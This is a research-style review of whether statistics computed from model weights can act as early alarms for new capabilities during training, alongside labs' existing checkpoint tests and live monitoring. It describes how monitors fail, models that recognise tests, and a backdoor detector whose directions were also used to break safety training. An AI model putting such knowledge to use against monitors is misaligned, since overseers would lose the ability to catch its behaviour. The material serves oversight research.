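AdamW divides each weight's averaged gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients, without taking singular directions into account. *Spectral Allocation* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this scaling reduces the imbalance between strong and weak directions but doesn't remove it.

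Suppose a large square weight matrix starts as noise with singular values between 0 and 2, and the gradient keeps the same directions for many steps. By the time gradient descent has built the first direction up to strength 3, the second has reached 0.3 and the third 0.03, so the spectrum shows one outlier, at 3.33. If the matrix has 768 directions, Muon brings all of them to strength 3 together. The singular values then fill a band from about 1.7 to 4.5 with no outlier, although the first direction is as strong as it was under gradient descent.

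In real training, the weak directions of the gradient keep changing, so Muon wouldn't build them all up evenly. A direction that persists could still stand out, but less than under gradient descent.

### What happens to the weights

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) compares the query, key and value matrices of a 0.5-billion-parameter Llama-type model after training with Muon or AdamW. It describes the singular values as consistently regularised under Muon but not under AdamW, though it shows this only in a plot, without summary numbers.

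Muon with weight decay λ provably pushes every singular value below 1/λ. In an image classifier with λ = 2, values that started above 0.5 fell below it within about 400 steps. An alarm based on changes in the largest singular value could go off during those steps because of the decay setting alone. The λ values tested on language models, 2 and 4, are much stronger than usual, and with λ = 0.01 the limit would be 100.

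Other comparisons use the effective rank, which, like stable rank, estimates how many directions matter but gives more weight to the smaller ones. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

For singular values of 3, 1 and 1, it is about 2.6, while the stable rank is 1.22.

*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) reports that AdamW sharply lowered the stable rank of a small language model's weights, while Muon preserved it. In a small image model with a matching design, neither optimizer lowered it much, so a baseline for AdamW has to match the type of data as well as the optimizer. In a larger run, with a 124-million-parameter language model trained for 5,000 steps, the effective rank of one set of attention matrices was 58.0 under Muon and 22.2 under AdamW (by a slightly different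 formula). An alarm set to go off below 40 would have sounded in the AdamW run but, going by the final values, not in the Muon run.

This evidence calls for caution because the larger comparison used one random seed and an AI system wrote nearly all of the paper. The human researchers say they checked the claims and experimental logs, but one appendix figure is still a placeholder.

In networks that classify three-dimensional shapes, *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) also reports higher stable and effective ranks under Muon than under Adam at most layers of all three designs tested. *Muon^p* (2026) uses a variant of Muon with fractional powers like those in the table. Effective rank falls much more sharply under this variant than under Muon, especially early in training.

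Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, tested whether the shape of the spectrum matters for learning. They trained a 12-layer language model on 0.8 billion tokens and applied Muon's equalising step either to the largest singular values only or to all but the largest, with five cut-off points for each:

| Update rule | Final loss on held-out text | Effective rank of the weights |
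|---|---|---|
| Muon | 3.28 | Stays high |
| Equalise all but the largest values | 3.31 to 3.77 | Stays high |
| AdamW with warmup | 3.40 | Falls heavily |
| Equalise only the largest values | 3.43 to 3.88 | Falls furthest |

The effective rank doesn't track how well the models learned. AdamW had a lower loss than several variants whose weights kept a much higher rank. Goyal and Ramkumar conclude that a flat spectrum is easy to maintain and doesn't drive the loss.

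They also measured how much of each update changes the singular values. Any small update to a matrix splits into a part that stretches or shrinks its existing singular directions and a part that rotates them. For a square matrix of side 768, a random update would put only about 0.13% of its squared size into the first part. Every optimizer's share was larger than this but still very small. AdamW concentrated the stretching and shrinking on the directions that were already strongest, while Muon spread it almost evenly. Spectral monitoring therefore depends on a small part of each update that the optimizer shapes.

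*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 from Zhipu AI, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models pretrained with Muon. Pythia's developers used Adam, and Xu used AdamW in the grokking experiments, so alarm levels calibrated on those models may not carry over to models trained with Muon.

### Learning or shrinkage

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which shrinks all singular values by the same factor. On its own, it can't change the stable rank or make an outlier appear. Combined with gradient updates, it can do both, because the updates keep restoring useful components but not the initial noise.

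Suppose a component of strength 0.9 is hidden in noise whose singular values reach 2. If weight decay halves the noise while the gradient holds the component at 0.9, the noise singular values reach only 1 and an outlier appears at about 1.18, although the model has learned nothing new. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the noise takes about 23,000 steps to halve.

Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, measured how much of the spectral edge comes from each source. Each AdamW update is exactly the sum of a gradient part and a decay part, and the decay part is −ηωθ, where η is the learning rate, ω the decay strength and θ the current weights. Xu stacked five successive changes to the attention weights, found their strongest common direction, and calculated each part's share of the movement along it:

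| Task | Gradient share before grokking | Gradient share at grokking | Gradient share late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 97.6% | 5.3% | 87% |
| SCAN | 88.7% | 0.2% | 2% |

Weight decay causes the rest of the movement along this direction. A monitor of this direction therefore measures mostly learning before grokking and almost entirely shrinkage at grokking. That shrinkage may explain part of the large change in the eigenvalue gap at grokking. Xu describes a learning phase followed by a compression phase, but the Dyck models later returned to mostly gradient-driven movement. The windows may also be too long to separate changes before grokking from changes after it, as in Xu's earlier Dyck work.

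Xu also found that the two parts pushed in the same direction at grokking in every run that grokked. None of the controls showed this, but they had no weight decay, so there was no second part to compare.

To see what decay does after a capability has formed, Xu continued training a Dyck model that had already grokked, with four decay settings:

| Weight decay after grokking | Test accuracy | Overall size of the weights |
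|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 15.3 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 14.3 |

Removing weight decay made the weights 2.6 times as large, so the sum of their squared singular values rose about sevenfold, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Any alarm based on the size of singular values would falsely signal a major change in the model's capabilities.

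The weight decay rule can also change the spectrum. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) uses a rule that subtracts approximately the same amount from every singular value, instead of shrinking them all in proportion, so the weakest directions disappear fastest. In a 257-million-parameter Llama-type model, this cut the effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the loss on held-out text by only 1.1%. A similar loss doesn't guarantee the same abilities, and individual abilities weren't tested during pretraining.

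A developer can estimate how much weight decay contributes to the change between checkpoints without data, since that contribution depends only on the weights and the training settings. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, decay removes about 3% of every weight over 1,000 steps, and a monitor could add that back before computing a spectrum. But when a learned component holds steady, gradient updates are replacing exactly what decay removes, so the corrected changes would show steady growth in a component that isn't growing.

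Xu expects shrinkage to dominate the spectral edge in large language models, because their weights can shrink harmlessly along many directions. If so, the edge would be a poor signal of new capabilities in the models that matter most. Xu has tested this decomposition only on models with up to 1.5 million parameters.

### Learning-rate schedules and batch size

Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training (warmup) and lower it towards the end. Because the learning rate scales every weight change, either adjustment can create a gap in the spectrum of changes.

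Suppose ten successive weight changes are at right angles to one another. At a constant learning rate they have equal lengths, so every ratio between neighbouring singular values is 1. If the learning rate rises steadily during the window, their lengths might be 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and the singular values are the same numbers in descending order. The third ratio, the one Xu followed in GPT-2, is then 8/7, or 1.14, about the same as the peak Xu measured. Xu's readings came from later in training, so warmup can't explain them, though the learning-rate switch in that run could have had a similar effect. Dividing each change by its length before stacking would remove the effect.

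Warmup can also change the spectrum. In Goyal and Ramkumar's experiment, 250 steps of warmup left AdamW with a higher effective rank and lowered its final loss from 3.47 to 3.40. Muon's ranks were the same with and without warmup, though its loss was slightly worse. Because the AdamW model also learned more, its higher rank doesn't clearly show that the spectrum can change without learning. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training affected every optimizer. Updates shifted fastest from stretching singular directions towards rotating them over the last 600 of 1,530 steps. A monitor that tracks changes in singular values would probably detect the start of that phase, whatever the model was learning.

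Theory predicts that batch size affects weight spectra, but apparently no one has published measurements of this. In Olsen and colleagues' equation, the terms that push singular values apart grow with gradient noise, and smaller batches give noisier gradients. Smaller batches should therefore widen some gaps between singular values even without any learning.

Beneventano and colleagues derive a formula for how strongly gradient noise disturbs a Muon update. For a square gradient with singular values σᵢ, the disturbance is proportional to

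S = Σ 1/(σᵢ + σⱼ)², summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

If the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1, the pair 1 and 0.1 accounts for about 98% of this sum. Batch noise therefore mostly rotates the weak directions, and Muon then updates the weights along them at full strength. Reducing the batch size during a Muon run could add many small random components to the weights.

### Correcting for the recipe

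One remedy is for a developer to train small models before a large run with a new recipe, using the same recipe and data, then record how their spectra normally change and set alarm levels from those records. The closest published test is Xu's set of six matched grokking controls, one of which gave a false alarm. Those models were tiny, and nobody seems to have shown that a small model's spectral baseline predicts a large one's. Li's finding that small and large models can use different patterns for the same head gives some reason to doubt that it does.

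A developer could also compare a run with its own recent trend and raise an alarm only when a statistic departs from that trend. The developer knows when the learning rate or batch size will change and could ignore readings near those steps. The overall shape of the spectrum tends to settle early, so the run would soon provide a baseline. The closest tests of this idea, by Wang and colleagues and by Howe, used signals that require input data.

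The third remedy is to use statistics that keep direction, such as composition scores between heads. Their chance level depends only on the vector length, so the optimizer doesn't change it. But the optimizer can still hide a real connection. Suppose an earlier head writes to 64 dimensions of a 512-dimensional vector, a later head reads from 64, and they share one direction. If that direction dominates both matrices, the score is close to 1. If both spectra are perfectly flat, with all 64 singular values equal, that direction contributes only 1/64, or 0.016, below the chance level of 0.044.

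The connection would still be visible in the singular values of the product. If the largest singular value of each matrix is 1, the shared direction gives the product a singular value of 1, while the product of two randomly oriented heads of this size would reach only about 0.66. This would have to be checked on real heads, which may share a direction only partly.

Li tracked composition scores only in models trained with Adam, and nobody seems to have tested any of these corrections as an alarm across optimizers. Goyal and Ramkumar's experiment has most of what such a test needs, since their AdamW and Muon models share an architecture and training data. Someone would still have to save closely spaced checkpoints, record when each model learns induction, and check whether an alarm threshold set on the AdamW runs also works on the Muon runs.

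## What weight monitoring adds to ordinary tests in a large training run

An alarm that worked across optimizers would still have to compete with the tests that developers already run on their checkpoints. *All the labs' AI safety plans* (2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities during development, and they concentrate on biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomous AI development. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the usual times for testing are before deployment, during training and after deployment.

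Testing only the finished model can be too late. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" capability level, but during development for one at the "Critical" level. OpenAI therefore has to notice during training if a model reaches the Critical level, and it says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it runs its evaluations throughout.

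Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, such as a set amount of training compute. In principle, an alarm from weight monitoring could be one of these triggers.

### How developers use checkpoints now

Some developers use test results to steer training as well as to check it. *nostalgebraist's shortform* discusses a system card (the report a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks) in which the developer ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model and adjusted training until it passed most of them. The objection is that passing is weaker evidence of safety when the model was adjusted to pass. This objection would not apply to a weight statistic that played no part in training, unless the developer started using it to choose snapshots.

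On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, which is also used in aviation, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Its guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack its own sandboxes and find gaps in them. It also recommends live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also lists alignment tests run outside training, worst-case stress tests, and tracking whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

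In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting flags for misaligned behaviour across reinforcement-learning steps and using the counts to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

None of this work uses a statistic computed from weights alone, and no developer seems to report using one. Such a statistic is most likely to appear under an agreement that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's plan for Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyse "model internals" for monitoring training runs. That could mean weights or activations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with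 four firms*, Goodfire will publish what it learns.

Models' growing ability to recognise tests is one argument for adding a weight signal. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card, reviewed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this ability than in the previous model. But OpenAI's results suggest that tests are still informative. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, and models that scored better on the tests generally did better in real use too.

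### What the tests cost

A narrow probe takes about as much compute as a weight spectrum. Running a model with 50 billion parameters on one token takes about 10¹¹ operations, roughly two per parameter. An induction test on 100 repeated sequences of 100 tokens therefore takes about 10¹⁵ operations, about the same as finding the singular values of all the model's matrices. If a developer already has a probe for a capability, replacing it with a spectrum saves no compute and gives less specific information.

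A full battery of dangerous-capability tests takes far more compute than the induction test, although developers don't seem to publish figures. A battery of 1,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt, would use a billion tokens. That is about 10²⁰ operations, 100,000 times as many as the induction test. Yet running this battery at 100 checkpoints would take only about 0.05% of the compute Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4.

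The labour of testing may therefore cost more than the compute. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining mostly continues text, so testers may have to fine-tune it before it will attempt a long task, and some tests need specialists who try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Acting on an alarm can cost even more. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it conducted smaller-scale training and evaluations. A false alarm that led to a similar pause would cost much more than the tests that monitoring was meant to save.

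Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. This live monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Computing weight spectra would take a tiny fraction of that, but it couldn't replace the classifiers, which look for particular actions, such as data theft, as the model takes them.

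### Signals that need text but no named capability

Some methods fall between weight spectra and targeted tests, running the model on ordinary text without looking for any particular capability. They have some of the breadth of weight monitoring, and they also measure what the model does with its inputs.

The largest models studied appear in work on representation geometry, the shape of the cloud of internal vectors a model produces from many texts. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models on 15,000 sequences of web text. They kept the final-layer vector of the last token in each sequence and computed how the variance was divided among directions. Their main measure, effective rank, is calculated from these shares of variance rather than from the singular values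 of the weights.

The effective rank fell sharply during the learning-rate warmup, then rose two- to threefold, then fell again. During the rise, Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters learned which short sequences of words are common. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, stayed low and then jumped at about the time this learning levelled off. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved during both the rise and the second fall.

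The timing of the TriviaQA jump is interesting for early warning, but Li and colleagues only correlated the phases with performance and didn't measure how far in advance they could predict it. That would be difficult with these runs because every model went through the same phases, which leaves no runs without the capability in which to count false alarms, and because OLMo-2 7B went through further rises and falls later in training. A simple linear model also reproduced all three phases when some tokens were much more common than others and the internal vectors had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. The phases may therefore reflect general features of language-model training, and an alarm based on them would then give only a rough idea of how far training had progressed.

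The local learning coefficient, a more theoretical measure, describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a checkpoint. For a model with one weight w and a loss of w², the loss stays below 0.0001 when w is within 0.01 of zero. If the loss is w⁴, w can move ten times as far. The range of w that keeps the loss under a given limit grows as the square root of that limit in the first case and as its fourth root in the second, so the coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. In a large network, researchers estimate the coefficient by taking many small noisy steps around the checkpoint and measuring the average rise in loss. This requires training text and gradients.

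*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* uses this coefficient to divide the training of a small language model into stages. The model learned pairs of words, then longer phrases, and then developed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads. The stage boundaries are plateaus in the finished curve. This works well for describing a completed run, but it gives no advance warning, because anyone monitoring a live run would have to recognise a plateau before seeing what came after it.

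Each entry in the two-datapoint density matrix records how closely the losses on two examples from a fixed set fluctuate together over a window of training. If 100 examples fluctuate independently and equally, all the eigenvalues are 1. If ten of them become linked, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the largest eigenvalue rises to 5.5, and its eigenvector identifies those ten. A person could then read them and guess what the model was learning, which a stable rank does not allow. But the set must include examples that exercise the new capability, and the method seems not to have been scored as Howe scored induction, with a lead time, a fixed threshold and blocked runs.

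### Finding fine-tuned behaviour in weight differences

The closest practical success for weight analysis comes after pretraining, with a backdoor detector that Zhong and Raghunathan built from weight differences. It caught at least 93% of triggered responses with under 1% false positives. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by ΔW, the change adds exactly ΔW·a to the output for an input vector a, so everything that fine-tuning added at that layer lies along the output directions of ΔW. The detector tracks 40 of these directions per layer and records the lowest and highest alignment of the model's activations with each one so far. It flags any input whose alignment falls outside one of these ranges, then expands the range to include it.

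The rule's false-positive rate is easy to bound. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1 in n chance of being the highest so far along a given direction, and the same chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs. This is a worst case, because an unusual input often sets records along several directions at once.

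In one model backdoored through poisoned feedback during reinforcement learning, a single direction in layer 4 separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Directions that Zhong and Raghunathan built from contrasting pairs of sentences separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but separated triggered prompts from the rest less cleanly.

Detection was less reliable for broader changes. In three models that had gone through "unlearning" (fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge of a topic), the method caught between 36% and 95% of inputs about the removed topics, depending on the model. Zhong and Raghunathan also changed the models' behaviour by pushing activations along the directions, which partly restored hazardous knowledge in one model and broke the safety training of another on 82% of attempts.

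They also applied the method to three popular chat models without looking for a particular behaviour. It pointed to an emphasis on mathematical problem solving, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and they checked these findings against OLMo's public fine-tuning data. This is good evidence that weight differences can reveal training the investigator wasn't told about, which a monitor of unnamed capabilities would have to do.

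Fine-tuning, however, is much easier to analyse than pretraining, because it starts from a known, finished model and often changes it narrowly. Some of the backdoored models had low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts the change in each matrix to a small number of directions. If that number is 20 or less, the 20 strongest directions contain the whole change. The difference between two pretraining checkpoints includes everything the model learned between them, along with weight decay and noise from the choice of batches, and the interesting part may not be among the strongest directions.

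Because the detector uses activations, it flags unusual inputs rather than checkpoints in which something new has formed. During training, a half-learned behaviour might not yet have a strong direction of its own.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining may therefore be the best place to try weight monitoring in a large run. The model from before reinforcement learning serves as the known baseline, and developers already look for misaligned behaviour at that stage. But reinforcement learning changes a model more broadly than inserting a backdoor does, and Zhong and Raghunathan didn't follow any model through training.

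### Using an alarm to decide when to test

A weight alarm used to decide when to run fuller tests doesn't have to identify a new capability or give advance notice of it. If the alarm fires at the checkpoint where a capability first appears, the developer can test that checkpoint and find the capability without delay. Nowcasts, which detect a change only as it happens, could therefore trigger these tests even though they would fail as early warnings.

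All the inputs in this example are invented. A run has 100 checkpoints, and one dangerous capability first appears at a random one. The full battery always detects the capability once it has appeared. The developer runs the battery at every tenth checkpoint and whenever a weight alarm fires. The alarm has a 70% chance of firing at the checkpoint where the capability appears. The delay is the number of checkpoints between the capability's appearance and the first test that could catch it.

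| False-alarm rate per checkpoint | Average number of full tests | Average delay with the alarm | Average delay with the same number of evenly spaced tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5 | 1.31 | 3.86 |
| 10% | 19.5 | 1.05 | 2.08 |
| 30% | 37.4 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the alarm halves the average delay compared with an even schedule of the same number of tests. When the alarm misses a capability, the next test comes 3.5 checkpoints later on average, whether it was scheduled or triggered by a false alarm. The alarm misses 30% of the time, so the average delay is 0.3 × 3.5, or 1.05 checkpoints. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the developer tests so often that an even schedule does slightly better.

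The hit rate matters more than the false-alarm rate in this example. To match evenly spaced tests, an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate needs to catch about 40% of capabilities as they appear. An alarm that fired at random would do worse than evenly spaced tests, with an average delay of 3.1 checkpoints instead of 2.2, because random tests bunch together and leave long gaps. Even with a good alarm, a missed capability could go unnoticed for nine checkpoints, whereas with 19 or 20 evenly spaced tests, none goes unnoticed for more than five.

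Using a weight alarm to trigger full tests works better than a fixed schedule when the tests are too demanding to run often, the alarm is right reasonably often, and the developer can tolerate a longer worst-case delay before a full test. If the developer can run the full tests at every checkpoint, the alarm can't improve their timing. Short automated tests could also trigger the full tests, so the weight alarm needs to catch capabilities that the short tests miss.

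That last condition may not hold, because the capabilities that only a weight alarm would detect are the ones nobody has written a test for, so the battery it triggers may miss them. The example avoids this problem by assuming that the battery always works. In practice, the alarm would also have to trigger an open-ended search. OpenAI already runs a suitable kind of search. It says its auditor agents look for ways a model might misbehave, change the tasks and environment, and adapt their next attempt to the model's response. After an alarm, such a search could start from ordinary texts that activate the directions in which the weights had just changed unusually strongly. Nobody seems to have tried this on pretraining checkpoints.

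The hit rate of a weight-only alarm is also unknown. A developer could estimate it from earlier runs by saving closely spaced checkpoints, using existing tests to date when capabilities appeared, and counting how often the alarm fired at the right checkpoint. If the alarm caught 14 of 20 capabilities, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate would be about 46% to 88%, which is above the 40% needed in the example. The 20 capabilities would have to come from several independent runs, because capabilities that appear together in one run may all have set off the same alarm. The estimate would also apply only to capabilities like those tested. Induction and copying form early and are easy to date, so a good hit rate on them wouldn't establish that the alarm could catch a capability that forms much later, such as planning cyberattacks.
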